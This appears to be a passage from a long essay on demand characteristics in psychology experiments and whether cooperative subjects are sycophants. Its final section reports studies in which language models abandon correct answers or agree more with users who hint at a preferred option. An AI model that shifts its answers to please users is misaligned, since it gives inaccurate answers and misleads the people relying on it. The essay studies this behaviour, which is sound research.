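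Researchers could also make politeness harder. In the "bogus pipeline" method, which Edward Jones and Harold Sigall introduced in 1971, the researcher persuades people that a machine can read their true attitudes and asks them to predict its reading. People attached to the machine seem more willing to admit to feelings they would usually hide. If students still favoured the festival under these conditions, it would be hard to explain their answers as courtesy to a caller. But they might still predict whatever reading they thought the researcher expected.

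A more specific test would be to let Nora find out that the caller had confused the festival with another event. His approval would then be no evidence about the plan, so if she had relied on it as evidence, her confidence should fall from 75 per cent back to 50. If she was only trying to be agreeable, his mistake should matter much less while they are still talking. The researcher would have to discredit his knowledge without making him less likeable, because a loss of rapport could also reduce his influence. The friendly interviewer in Ostrom and Goldstein's experiment could have admitted halfway through that he didn't know what pay television was. Women who had treated his "good" as evidence should then have moved back towards their original answers, while those who mainly wanted to get along with him would have had little reason to change.

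## How much knowing the hypothesis changes what people do

Compliance can explain verbal conditioning only if people's wish to help an experimenter is strong enough to produce the effect. In the Harvard repetition of Greenspoon's experiment, the typical subject nearly doubled their rate of plural nouns, which seems to require more than a weak wish to help.

Researchers can measure the strength of that wish by telling the hypothesis to some participants, chosen at random. Everyone does the same task, so any reliable difference between the groups comes from hearing the hypothesis. Richman and colleagues ran such a test, in which a stranger told half their students about the experimenter's interest in "I" and "we".

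*Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion* describes a review that recommended this test. The reviewers found little convincing evidence that "good subjects" explain experimental results, and thought that participants usually want to follow instructions well rather than support a particular hypothesis. The two motives are hard to separate in the card task because a student who hears "good" may take it to mean she is following the instructions well.

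### The average effect and the range around it

Coles, Wyatt and Frank (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, combined 252 results from 52 studies in which researchers varied what they told participants about the hypothesis. On average, participants' responses shifted slightly towards the hypothesis they had heard (g = 0.21, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31).

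The statistic g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.21 means the average person who knew the hypothesis scored further in the expected direction than about 58 per cent of those who didn't know it. With no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent.

The confidence interval describes the uncertainty about the average effect, while the prediction interval, from −0.46 to 0.89, describes where the effect in a new, similar study would probably fall. The prediction interval is much wider because the studies really differed from one another, so adding more of them would not narrow it much. Given the variation Coles and colleagues found, and again assuming a bell curve, about a quarter of effects should be negative, meaning that people moved away from the hypothesis.

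Suppose a treatment really raises scores by 0.3 standard deviations, and only the treated subjects guess what the experimenter expects. An average demand effect would make the treatment look nearly twice as strong as it is, at 0.51. A demand effect of −0.3 would hide it completely, and one of −0.46 would make it seem to do slight harm. If the treatment did nothing at all, demand could still produce an apparent effect in either direction. (If the control group felt the same pressure, the demand effects would cancel out when the researcher compared the groups.)

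Negative effects are easiest to understand when people dislike the hypothesis. In a 2024 paper by Seetahul and Greitemeyer, habitual players of violent video games played down their aggression when they believed the researchers wanted to link it to the games. Few people could feel that strongly about pronouns, but someone like Frank might avoid "I" just because he resents being steered.

### Knowing what the researcher expects and wanting to help

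In *The good-subject effect* (2008), Nichols and Maner had a secret accomplice tell 100 participants the supposed hypothesis before they began. Participants tended to confirm it, but how much depended on their attitude to the experiment or experimenter. That fits Dulany's formula, in which knowledge has little effect without the motivation to comply. None of the participants admitted to knowing the hypothesis, so a final interview would not have revealed this effect.

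De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (*Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, 2019) separated knowing the hypothesis from being willing to act on it, on a much larger scale. They tested about 19,000 people in online experiments using eleven tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, making a risky investment or pressing two keys in turn for ten minutes. They told some people, "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will" give, invest or work more than they normally would, and told others that they expected less. In other experiments they replaced the prediction with a request beginning "You will do us a favor if".

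When the researchers only stated what they expected, people who had heard "more" differed from those who had heard "less" by an average of 0.13 standard deviations, and in most tasks the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers asked for a favour, the gap averaged about 0.6 and was significant in every task. Yet the two wordings changed people's beliefs about the hypothesis by similar amounts. The request seems to have worked mainly by giving people a reason to act on what they knew. (People could only say whether they thought the researchers wanted a high or a low result, so the request may also have made them more certain.)

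In one experiment, de Quidt and colleagues had people do a task twice, the second time asking them, as a favour, to change their behaviour in a particular direction. About 65 per cent did so, 30 per cent did not change, and 5 per cent did the opposite. So most people will oblige a researcher they have never met if asked. In the card task nobody makes such a request, and much of the disagreement is about whether subjects hear "good" as one.

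### Putting limits on demand

Researchers can use the same cues to estimate how much of a result demand might explain. In one version of the sharing game, people divide a dollar with a stranger. If those told that the researchers expect generosity give 35 cents on average, and those told the opposite give 31, then people under no pressure should give an amount in between. The method assumes that people on the whole try to help the researcher rather than defy them, and that the deliberate cue is stronger than any hint already in the experiment.

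Researchers can put limits on a treatment's effect by giving treated and untreated people opposite cues. De Quidt and colleagues did this to test whether pay makes people press keys faster. For the lower limit, they compared paid people cued to do less with unpaid people cued to do more, and for the upper limit they did the reverse. When the cues were statements of what the researchers expected, the limits on the effect of pay were 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations. When the cues were requests for a favour, the limits were 0.23 and 1.21. Even the lowest figure is above zero, so a wish to please can't be the whole reason that paid people worked harder.

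An experimenter could try this with Taffel's cards. He would tell students who were going to hear "good" that he expected them to make fewer sentences with "I" and "we", and tell students who were going to hear nothing that he expected them to make more. If the first group still used those pronouns more than the second, cooperation with the stated expectation could not be the reason.

However, the method's second assumption would probably fail. A single sentence at the start might not outweigh several dozen "goods" that seem to contradict it, and students might reasonably believe the "goods" instead. A request for a favour would be harder to ignore, but most students could easily grant it, so the limits might be too far apart to rule out much.

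### Online participants who knew and did not act

In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) set out to test a method for reducing demand effects but found no demand effect. Their 2,252 participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and each had completed more than 500 tasks there.

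One experiment repeated the sharing game from de Quidt and colleagues with real money. In another, participants imagined being a vet who infects animals with deadly diseases for research that will save other animals, and decided whether to quit. In the third, participants rated how warmly they felt towards people who shared their politics, before and after seeing pictures of a politician flashed too fast for most of them to identify. The researchers told different participants that the pictures would increase warmth, reduce it or leave it unchanged.

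| Experiment | What researchers measured | Heard "more" | Control | Heard "less" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sharing a dollar | Thought the hypothesis was a large gift | 57% | 14% | 7% |
| | Average gift | 35 cents | 32 cents | 31 cents |
| Vet's dilemma | Thought the hypothesis was that people would quit | 85% | 61% | 32% |
| | Chose to quit | 58% | 55% | 53% |
| Flashed pictures | Thought the hypothesis was greater warmth | 60% | 31% | 25% |
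| | Change in warmth on a 100-point scale | 0.04 | 0.14 | −0.19 |

The cues changed what people believed about the hypothesis in all three experiments, but none of the differences in behaviour was statistically significant. After pooling the experiments, Woodley and colleagues ruled out average effects larger than 0.20 standard deviations in either direction.

This is good evidence that knowledge alone need not change behaviour much, but it does not rule out small effects. The sharing game was one of the few tasks in which the earlier researchers had found a clear response to a simple statement. They estimated an effect of 0.26 standard deviations for people who heard "more". The new estimate was 0.13, but its interval reached 0.31, so the two experiments do not really conflict.

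In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) tested whether knowing the hypothesis makes a treatment look more effective. They repeated five political science experiments in surveys of more than 12,000 people. In one, participants read about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally. Some read an article that stressed the group's right to free speech, which usually makes readers more willing to allow the rally. Telling participants the hypothesis beforehand did not increase the treatment's effect in this experiment or the other four.

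Some people had not taken in the hypothesis and could not pick it out from a list a few minutes later. Helping the researchers was also difficult because each reader saw only one version of the article. To confirm the hypothesis, she had to work out that other people were reading a different version and how her answer should differ from theirs.

Mummolo and Peterson then offered some people 25 cents to answer in line with the hypothesis. The bonus worked on Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in an experiment about attacking a country that was developing nuclear weapons. People are less willing to attack if the country is a democracy, and the bonus increased that difference by 14 percentage points. In an experiment on welfare, the increase was about 5 points and borderline significant. Among people recruited through a survey company, who seemed less attentive, the bonus made no detectable difference.

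### Why the card task may be different

A student in the card task who wants to help can start her next sentence with "I", without having to imagine another group. If she has guessed correctly, the experimenter says "good" at once. She may hear the word dozens of times from someone in the same room, whereas Prolific participants read one line on a screen from someone they will never meet. Woodley and colleagues suggest that anonymity and the lack of rapport may be why their participants did not bother to help. They also report that most studies in the meta-analysis used students in person, and that the effects were smaller online.

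A face-to-face setting may not be enough to produce large effects, though. Winichakul and colleagues asked participants for favours in four other economic tasks and found small, inconsistent effects both in a laboratory and online.

The response itself is probably a bigger difference. People have views about generosity, animal suffering and politics, and to please a researcher they would have to give money away or misstate an opinion. Hardly anyone minds whether a sentence starts with "I" or "he". This should matter under the model de Quidt and colleagues use, in which a person values an action both for its own sake and for pleasing the experimenter. The second value is how much she wants to please him multiplied by how strongly she believes he wants the action. The less she minds departing from what she would otherwise have done, the further a given wish to please will move her.

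Their results only partly support this. When the experimenters asked for a favour, people who earned nothing for pressing keys responded about three and a half times as strongly as people who earned a cent per hundred points. But in the other tasks, people responded no more strongly when the money was imaginary than when it was real.

Students may also be more eager to help than experienced online workers, because many study psychology and some will have met the experimenter. But paid workers need researchers to approve their work, which gives them a reason to please that students don't have. De Quidt and colleagues found little difference between Mechanical Turk workers and a less experienced panel chosen to represent the American population, so experience by itself may not matter much.

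Stating the hypothesis plainly may also be the wrong kind of cue. *Addressing Demand Artifacts in Psychological Research (and Beyond)* describes demand as generally working through subtle cues that researchers don't notice, and Orne thought obvious ones could backfire. "Good" is not exactly subtle, but it conveys that someone is pleased without announcing a prediction, so it may be closer to "you will do us a favor" than to "we expect".

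Richman and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on the card task. Early on, the informed students used "I" or "we" in about 1.5 more sentences out of ten than the other students did. That lead was substantial, since someone choosing pronouns at random would use those two in only about 3.3 sentences out of ten. The lead later shrank, but this does not show that cooperation is weak, because many of the other students had worked out the rule by then.

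### A small average and a near-total difference

An average effect of 0.2 looks tiny beside the result of Page's attitude experiment because the two measure different things. Page grouped students by how they had actually responded to the cues, using their own reports, and found that those who knew what he expected and cooperated produced the whole effect. The meta-analysis mostly measures the average effect of giving people a cue, which includes people who missed it, didn't care or did the opposite.

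A small average effect can hide complete cooperation by a few people. In Page's class, 30 per cent cooperated and scored about 4.6 on average, while everyone else scored about zero. Suppose telling a similar class the hypothesis raised the share of cooperators to 40 per cent and left the other nine students in ten behaving as they would have anyway. The class average would rise by 0.46 points. The standard deviation would be about 2.2, so g would be about 0.21, the same as the average in the meta-analysis.

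The same g would result if a weak influence moved every student by about half a point. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to look at individual scores, as Page and Lumia did when they found two peaks in the pronoun data. Page's comparison still doesn't show that knowing his hypothesis caused the extreme ratings, because he didn't randomly assign who would know it.

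## Whether the cooperative subject is a sycophant

Page's cooperative students gave him the result he seemed to want, and many of their ratings probably did not match their feelings. This looks like sycophancy, which means saying what pleases a listener at the expense of truth or sound judgment. An ordinary flatterer works out what the listener wants to hear and says it to win favour, without believing it, and the listener ends up with a false impression. In an experiment, some of these features can be present without the others.

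The table applies the five tests to three people. The first is Ruth, the student who knows that "good" follows "I" and "we" and willingly goes along. The second is the woman who marked her husband's name, Bill, "bad" for the purposes of Page's experiment. The third is Nora, who told a telephone caller that a festival would probably be worth the cost. She has two columns, one for the possibility that the caller persuaded her and one for the possibility that she was only being agreeable.

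| Test | Ruth | The woman who rated "Bill" | Nora, if persuaded | Nora, if only agreeable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worked out what the listener wanted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fitted her words to it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did so for the listener's favour | Unclear | Unclear | No | Yes, to keep the call pleasant |
| Said what she did not believe | No | Apparently | No | Yes |
| Cost to truth | Only in what the experimenter concludes | Yes | Little | Yes |

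Ruth passes the test of belief because she made up the sentence "I walked to the station", and nobody takes it as an account of her morning. Starting with "he" would not make her more truthful. But the experimenter counts her pronouns and may conclude that saying "good" strengthened a habit, when she was doing him a kindness. If he then asks whether she noticed anything and she says no, she is lying, and that lie matters more than anything she said about the cards.

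The woman who rated "Bill" seems a clearer case of sycophancy, since a scale from pleasant to unpleasant is meant to record an opinion. However, Page thought that some students who had spotted the pairings might take the scales for a test of whether they had caught on. For those students, "bad" would be the correct answer to a question about which words went with the name, and giving it would not be insincere. The woman also explained what she had done when asked, which few flatterers would do.

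### Helping science or looking good

Orne thought subjects cooperate because they want to help science. In 1965, Milton Rosenberg offered a less generous explanation. He thought people come to a psychology experiment expecting the psychologist to judge their abilities or mental health, and want to be judged favorably. He called this concern evaluation apprehension. *People studying people* (Rosnow and Rosenthal, 1997) gives examples of subjects' questions that Rosenberg took as signs of it, such as whether the experimenter wanted to find out "whether I'm some kind of neurotic".

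Rosenberg tested the idea by changing an experiment that Cohen had published in 1962. Fenton (1971) describes both versions in *Subjects' Attitudes Toward Psychological Research as a Determinant of Experimental Results*. Cohen paid people 50 cents, $1, $5 or $10 to write an essay supporting a position they opposed, and then measured their opinions. The less he paid them, the more their opinions shifted towards that position. Cohen took this as support for cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people who argue against their own view for very little money feel uncomfortable and change the view to justify what they did.

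Rosenberg suspected that the larger sums looked out of proportion to the work. People might conclude that the experimenter was secretly testing something else, perhaps whether money could buy their opinions, and refuse to show any change. So he presented the essay and the opinion questionnaire as two unrelated experiments. This time the better-paid people changed their opinions more.

The reversal fits Rosenberg's account, although separating the two parts would also weaken many other cues. If he was right, Cohen's best-paid subjects tried to win the experimenter's good opinion by not agreeing with the essay. A sycophant also wants to be well thought of, but tries to achieve this by telling people what they would like to hear. Someone with evaluation apprehension may do the same, or do the opposite to look independent.

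The word "apprehension" may also be too strong. Christensen (1982), in *Assessment of the Existence of the Anxiety Component in Evaluation Apprehension*, had 250 students rate photographs of fifteen middle-aged men from −10 (strongly dislike) to +10 (strongly like). Half had read that the task could identify maladjusted students and that mature people like strangers more. The other half had read that they were a comparison group and that the researchers would average their answers. The first group's ratings averaged about 2.0 and the second group's about 1.2. But the first group was no more anxious than the second, whether the students answered an anxiety questionnaire before, during or after the task, and both groups were about as calm as students usually are.

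Christensen concluded that subjects want to present themselves well and use whatever cues show them how. These students had learned what a mature person would answer and moved a little towards it; they were not supporting a hypothesis about photographs.

### What subjects say about their reasons

Few people mention science when they explain why they volunteered. *A Scale to Measure Motivation and Behaviour in Psychological Experiments* (Flay, 1972) cites a survey of volunteers for a sensory deprivation experiment, in which half had come out of curiosity, 21 per cent for the money and only 7 per cent to help science. Many students take part because their course requires it. In a 1962 survey at New York University, about 40 per cent of such students had unfavourable feelings about it, from irritation to fear.

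This is awkward for Orne's account, but a person's reason for taking part may differ from her reason for cooperating once she is there. Someone who came for the money may still want her participation to be useful.

Rosnow and Leona Aiken approached the question indirectly by asking 88 psychology students how similar various situations were to one another, including "being a subject in a psychology experiment". The students rated being a subject as most similar to giving anonymously to charity and working free as a laboratory assistant. They rated it as less similar to taking a final exam, being interviewed for a job, obeying a no-smoking sign and not arguing with a professor. Rosnow and Aiken included the last two because Stanley Milgram, who had studied obedience to authority, thought that subjects mainly do as they are told. The students therefore saw the role much as Orne did. But the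 study didn't test whether they act on that view, and their answers may partly reflect a wish to see themselves as charitable.

Fenton tested whether people who think well of psychological research are more cooperative. He measured 144 University of Manitoba students' opinions of experiments on live animals, gave them a questionnaire on their attitudes to psychological research, played them a speech in favour of animal experiments, and measured their opinions again. On the opinion scale, which ran from 10 to 60, the quarter of students with the least favourable attitudes to research moved 2.7 points towards the speech's position, and the quarter with the most favourable attitudes moved 6.8.

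Fenton took this as evidence that students who value research comply more. But animal experiments are research, so these students might sincerely find the arguments for them more convincing. The students' attitudes to research had almost no connection with their opinions before the speech, which weakens this objection but doesn't eliminate it.

The results for verbal conditioning are mixed. Fenton cites an experiment by Holmes and Applebaum in which some students first took part in three studies designed to seem interesting and important, while others took part in three that seemed dull and useless. The first group later conditioned better. However, Page found no relationship between attitudes to research and performance in a verbal conditioning task, and neither did Kennedy and Cormier.

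There is also some evidence that subjects care how they look to the person who reads their answers. Rosnow and Rosenthal describe an experiment in which Irwin Silverman had students read a short argument for giving lectures on closed-circuit television. The students agreed with it more if they knew they were in an experiment, as Orne would expect, and also if they had to sign their answers. An anonymous answer is as useful to science as a signed one, so at least some of the extra agreement from students who signed was probably meant to make them look good to the reader.

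### When helping makes the subject look bad

In most experiments the two motives lead to the same behaviour. In *Demand Characteristics and the Set to Cooperate*, Orne (1966) wrote that a student feels she has helped if the results support the hypothesis and also reflect well on her, and that these aims are usually "quite compatible". A student in the card task who says "I" more often can both please the experimenter and feel she has solved his puzzle.

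In 1970 Harold Sigall, Elliot Aronson and Thomas Van Hoose tested whether subjects cared more about helping science or about looking good. In one condition, subjects could tell what the experimenter hoped to find, but they also had reason to think that behaving that way would make them look bad on an important psychological trait. It was as if students in the card task had learned that the experimenter wanted more sentences with "I", but also that he regarded people who say "I" a lot as self-centred. Subjects who cared most about science should have confirmed the hypothesis anyway, but these subjects protected their image instead.

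This is strong evidence that Orne's motive has limits, but weaker evidence about why people cooperate when they have nothing to lose. A man who won't lend his car to a neighbour who often crashes may still lend him a ladder out of kindness. The outcome also depends on how unpleasant the trait is and how much the hypothesis seems to matter, and there is no obvious way to make the two equally strong.

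John Adair and B. S. Schachter argued that the result was itself an artifact of the procedure. When they modified it, subjects chose helping the experimenter over looking good. Another team challenged that finding and reported that subjects again chose to look good. Rosnow and Rosenthal concluded that both motives are real and that the setting affects which one is stronger. That seems right, although it makes a subject's behavior in a new experiment hard to predict.

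### People who want approval

If subjects change their speech to win the experimenter's approval, those who want approval most should change the most. But scores on Douglas Crowne and David Marlowe's scale of need for approval did not predict conditioning among the sixty women Rosenthal and colleagues tested, or among Spielberger's earlier subjects.

Women with a stronger need for approval tended to arrive earlier (a correlation of 0.40), so they seem to have wanted to make a good impression. They were also less likely to show awareness of the rule (−0.30). They may have missed it, or thought that admitting they had noticed it would spoil the experiment. Most of the sixty women thought the purpose was to assess their personality, because they had filled in personality questionnaires beforehand. A woman who thought this might well have worried about what her choice of pronouns showed about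 her, and not wanted to say "I" too often.

Corneille and Lush describe a more favourable result from 1972. Goldstein and colleagues predicted that volunteers would respond more to "good" in the card task than non-volunteers, because they thought volunteers had a greater need for approval. The volunteers did respond more. But volunteers also tend to be more intelligent, more sociable and more interested in research, and any of these traits could help them find the rule or make them want to follow it.

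In Nichols and Maner's experiment, people with a stronger tendency to give socially desirable answers were less likely to confirm the hypothesis an accomplice had told them. Perhaps they thought it more respectable not to let the tip influence them. The result is not what one would expect if cooperative subjects were mainly people who crave approval.

Vogel and colleagues (2019) found larger evaluative conditioning effects in people who were more agreeable and in people who were more neurotic. Corneille and Lush suggest that agreeable people may be better at playing the good subject and that neurotic people may worry more about the experimenter's judgment. If so, one experiment could include both the cooperative subjects Orne described and the apprehensive ones Rosenberg described, and their data would look the same.

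### Subjects who do not cooperate

Stephen Weber and Thomas Cook reviewed this research in 1972 and distinguished four roles subjects might play. The good subject tries to confirm the hypothesis, and the negativistic subject tries to defeat it. The faithful subject follows the instructions and doesn't act on any suspicions. The apprehensive subject tries to look good.

Flay objected to listing apprehension as a role alongside the good, negativistic and faithful ones. Those roles describe what a person does about the hypothesis, whereas apprehension is a reason for doing it. Someone afraid of looking stupid may confirm the hypothesis to show that she has understood it, or go against it to show that she can't be led. Flay agreed with Weber and Cook that the behaviour cited as evidence for the good subject could almost always come from a wish to be judged well instead.

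The distinction matters for sycophancy because a good subject in this sense might have any motive. A student who wants to help science may even prefer to be a faithful subject and behave naturally.

Flay asked 140 students how much they agreed with sixty statements about taking part in research. He found that statements about the good and negativistic roles belonged to one factor, a group of answers that tend to go together, and statements about the faithful role belonged to another. So wanting to help or thwart the experimenter seems to be separate from wanting to follow the instructions honestly.

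Negativistic subjects can be very good at working out what the experimenter wants. Fenton quotes a student who could repeat either a weight-judging task or a less pleasant one of tasting bitter solutions. She disliked psychologists and attempts to control behaviour, and explained, "I chose tastes because I knew you wanted me to pick the weights". In a verbal conditioning experiment by Holmes, only 14 of the 30 people who knew the rule consistently followed it. The other 16 show that people can recognise a listener's wishes without giving in to them, although some may just not have cared, rather than set out to be difficult.

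Orne had not seen deliberate sabotage in his own laboratory. In Orne (1973), *Communication by the total experimental situation*, he attributed this to how he recruited and treated his subjects, and expected that a bored experimenter who treated people like objects could easily produce sabotage.

Christensen later reviewed the research on all four roles and found conclusive support for none of them. *Positive Self-Presentation* (Christensen, 2017) argues that one motive, the wish to present oneself well, can replace all four. This theory is simpler, but it is hard to say which results it rules out. Subjects might give in to a persuasive message to look open-minded or resist it to look strong, so a researcher has to know beforehand which they will find more flattering.

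### Whether compliant subjects are sincere

The three ways of complying that Corneille and Lush distinguish (faking, imagining and unknowingly producing an experience) are not equally honest.

Suppose three women rate the name Bill after hearing it with unpleasant words, and all three know what the researcher expects:

- Anna likes the name as much as ever and marks it "bad".
- Beth thinks about a Bill who bullied her at school until the name really does seem unpleasant, and then marks it "bad".
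- Clare expects the name to seem unpleasant, and it does. As far as she can tell, the feeling came by itself.

Only Anna is plainly insincere, because the scale asks how the name seems to her and she gives an answer she knows to be wrong. Beth reports a feeling she has, which Corneille and Lush compare to the fear of someone watching a horror film who knows that nothing on the screen is real. Beth might still mislead the researcher if she let him think that the word pairs alone had changed her mind. Clare can't correct that impression, because she doesn't know that anything else influenced her.

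Corneille and Lush call Clare's ability phenomenological control. They think people use the same ability to respond to a hypnotist's suggestions, with or without a trance. The person acts in line with a goal but experiences the result as involuntary. People differ in how well they do this, and in one study the differences were fairly stable over 25 years.

An early experiment by Orne shows how hard it can be to tell which of these has happened. He had hypnosis demonstrated to two sections of a psychology course. One section saw the demonstration subjects' dominant hand become rigid and was told, falsely, that this was a standard reaction to hypnosis. An experimenter then hypnotised volunteers from both sections without knowing which demonstration they had seen. Five of the nine volunteers from the misinformed section developed a rigid dominant hand, while none from the other section developed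 rigidity in that hand alone. The five had certainly picked up the idea from the demonstration, but they could have stiffened their hands on purpose, or could equally have felt them stiffen and been surprised.

Anna would find it harder to fake an indirect measure than a rating scale. The Implicit Association Test, for example, estimates attitudes from how quickly people sort words and pictures. If she fakes only her rating, her dislike of "Bill" should disappear on the indirect test, while Beth's and Clare's should remain. Evaluative conditioning does show up on such tests, so Corneille and Lush conclude that faking cannot be the whole explanation. But people can still fake these tests, and the results don't distinguish Beth from Clare.

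The same question arises for Nora, who may have talked herself into liking the festival while the caller was still on the line.

Sincerity doesn't settle whether someone is a sycophant. A courtier might so want the king to be a great poet that he comes to love every poem the king writes. He believes what he says, but his praise is useless as a guide to the poems because it depends on what the king wants to hear. Beth and Clare are in a similar position if their feelings about "Bill" depend on what the researcher hopes to find. But Clare may not be thinking of the researcher at all. Corneille and Lush point out that a person can expect an effect without supposing that the experimenter expects it too, in which case there is no listener to please.

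### The case for calling cooperative subjects sycophants

Cooperative subjects do most of what sycophants do. They look for signs of what a more powerful person wants and give it to him, and he believes something false as a result. Page's class is the best example. Without his questionnaire, Page could have reported that pairing words with syllables changes how people feel about the syllables, when a cooperative minority had produced the whole effect.

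Cooperative subjects also leave the experimenter worse off by trying to help. He may hope for a particular result, but he is running the experiment to find out whether his hypothesis is true. Similarly, a patient may tell an eager doctor that the new pills are working when they aren't. She may be fond of him and want nothing in return, but he will keep prescribing the pills. Some subjects also keep to Orne's pact of ignorance afterwards, which makes the researcher less likely to discover his mistake.

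It also doesn't help much that each answer is trivial. A student harms nobody by calling "yof" pleasant, but psychologists built theories of attitude on such ratings and needed years of argument to find out how far they could trust them.

### The case against

A sycophant usually wants something from the person he flatters, but most subjects have already earned their pay or course credit by turning up, and many will never see the experimenter again. They also seem to care more about helping the experiment than about pleasing the experimenter. In the 1973 paper, Orne reports that his subjects took several needles in good humour when a study required repeated blood samples, but became visibly annoyed when an assistant missed the vein and needed a second try to get a single sample. Someone trying to win the assistant's favour would have said it didn't matter.

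Subjects also have good reason to think that their job is to cooperate. One of Orne's students, George Smiltens, offered fried grasshoppers to casual acquaintances, and many refused. He then asked others to help with a psychological experiment, took out a stopwatch and told them to eat as many as they could in thirty seconds. Nearly all of them began at once. It would be odd to call them sycophants, just as it would be odd to call an actor a flatterer for declaring his love to a woman he has just met at rehearsal. They had agreed to take part in an experiment and assumed that eating the grasshoppers was the task.

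The comparison with an actor works well for Ruth. The card task allows any of the six pronouns, so she can oblige the experimenter without breaking a rule or saying anything false. It works less well for Anna, because the researcher asks for her own opinion on a rating scale and relies on getting it. Her best defence is that the researcher may have deceived her first, as Page deceived his students. People who have realised that the stated purpose is false may reasonably wonder whether to take the rating scales at face value.

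### Whether sycophancy requires a motive

Much of this disagreement is about what "sycophant" means. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle calls a person who praises everything just to be pleasant obsequious, and one who does it for his own advantage a flatterer. If a sycophant is a flatterer in this sense, the evidence does not justify calling cooperative subjects sycophants as a group. Some want to look good, some want to be useful, and the questionnaires that measure a need for approval don't reliably identify the subjects who change their speech. If the word also covers obsequious people, many more subjects qualify.

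AI researchers usually disregard motive and call an assistant sycophantic if, for instance, it gives up a correct answer when the user objects. By that standard Anna is a sycophant, whatever she hoped to gain. Ruth probably isn't, because she had no correct pronoun to give up.

A definition based only on behaviour would count Nora as a sycophant because she changed her answer after learning what the caller thought, even if she had good reason to believe that he knew more about the festival than she did. It would be fairer to ask whether she moved further than his opinion justified. In the earlier example, his approval should have raised her confidence in the plan from 50 to 75 per cent. If one "good" took her to 95 per cent, she treated it as if an informed person were nineteen times as likely to favour a good plan as a bad one, instead of three times. We would not need to know her motive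 to see that she had erred in the direction the listener wanted. The difficulty with this test is deciding how much his opinion was worth.

Another objection to using the word "sycophant" for AI is that it presupposes a human agent. Calling a person a sycophant means accusing him of hiding his own opinion because he wants to be liked. A language model may have nothing that corresponds to this, and a researcher who calls its agreement sycophantic can seem to have explained the agreement when she has only described it. A plainer term, such as "excessive agreement with the user", would avoid the problem.

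Researchers can reasonably use "sycophant" to describe a pattern in the answers, since the pattern does harm whatever the motive behind it, provided they don't treat that motive as established. Psychologists were tempted to make the same assumption about people. A student who marks "yof" as pleasant may be flattering the experimenter, helping science, solving a puzzle or reporting a feeling, and the mark is the same in each case.

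## Whether approval-trained assistants are conditioned or cooperating

Approval during training changes a language model itself, while approval during a conversation is only more text for the model to respond to. Greenspoon's students could not separate these two effects, because a murmur that might have been strengthening a habit also gave them information about the listener.

Preference-based training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine which words it produces, so that answers like the ones raters preferred become more likely. The calculation uses only the answers and the ratings, so it works the same way whether or not anything in the model represents what the raters wanted. At this level, the view that approval strengthens speech automatically is true because of how the training is defined.

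It is much less clear what the approval strengthens. Suppose raters prefer an answer that calls a user's poem moving. The update could make the word "moving" more likely, or praise for poems, or agreement with whatever a user seems to hope is true. Usually it will do a little of each, and the ratings don't show which effect will matter most later.

A model's weights normally stay fixed during a conversation. If a user writes "good", the model's next answer may change because that word is now part of the text it is continuing, but nothing has been reinforced. (A company may train on the conversation later, and some assistants save notes about their users, but the model reads those notes as more text.) So an assistant that adapts to a user's opinion halfway through a conversation must be responding to cues in a way it had already learned. Orne's subjects likewise arrive at the laboratory already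 able to guess what people want.

Early work by Ethan Perez and colleagues (2022) and Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) linked sycophancy to preference training. Training could have taught assistants fixed habits, such as saying "yes" or repeating an answer the user has mentioned, or a more general strategy of inferring what the listener wants to hear and supplying it. Only the second is much like cooperation. The two possibilities predict different responses when researchers change how the user's view appears.

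| The user's view is | Fixed habits of agreement | Inferring what the listener wants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversed | A habit of repeating the user's claim follows it; a habit of saying "yes" does not | The answer follows it |
| Hinted at | The answer changes only if the hint contains a familiar form of words | The answer changes in line with what the hint reveals, however it is worded |
| Hidden | Everyone gets the same answer | Everyone gets the same answer, unless something else gives the view away |
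| Attributed to someone else | A habit of repeating claims works as well as before | The answer changes less, unless the user seems to agree with that person |

An assistant might also treat the user's opinion as evidence, as Nora could when the caller approved of the festival. Its answers would then also shift to match if the user's opinion were reversed, so that shift alone can't show that the assistant is trying to please the user.

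### Right and wrong suggestions

Arvin (2025), in *Check My Work?*, put 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions to five OpenAI models. In the control condition, an imaginary student asked only for the right answer. In the others, the student first asked "Is it...?" about one of the options, or mentioned two and said the answer was one of them. The student's suggestion was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

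The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, answered 68 per cent of the questions correctly in the control condition. Its accuracy rose by up to 14.7 percentage points when the student mentioned the right answer and fell by up to 15 when the student mentioned only wrong ones. For GPT-4o, the gap between these two conditions was about 8 points. GPT-4.1-nano switched 18.8 per cent of the time to an answer the student had mentioned and only 2.8 per cent of the time to any other answer.

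On one question, GPT-4.1-nano gave a wrong answer, C, a probability of 20.7 per cent in the control condition and 98.9 per cent after the student suggested it. This increase is far too large to be a sensible response to evidence. It would be justified only if a student were about 340 times as likely to suggest C when it was right as when it was wrong, whereas the figure in Nora's case was three.

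These results rule out a fixed preference for particular answers, but they don't show that the models inferred a wish. A student who asks "Is it C?" may neither know nor care whether it is C, and a model that tends to choose whatever option the prompt mentions would produce the same numbers. Researchers could test this by having the student say that a friend had ruled out C. A model following the student's meaning should then avoid C, while one that favours any mentioned option should still tend to choose it.

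### The same wish in different words

Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about twenty everyday decisions with no correct answer, such as what to call a cat or whether to rent or buy a home. The user's question was neutral ("Is Luna the better choice?"), confident ("Luna is the better choice, right?") or tentative ("Luna is the better choice, maybe?"). The models could answer only yes or no. Parikh asked about both options in each decision so that a model's preference for one option would cancel out.

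The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers for the whole group and for several individual models.

| Model | Neutral | "right?" | "maybe?" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of 106 | 48 | 41 | 68 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91 | 95 | 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 59 | 20 | 76 |
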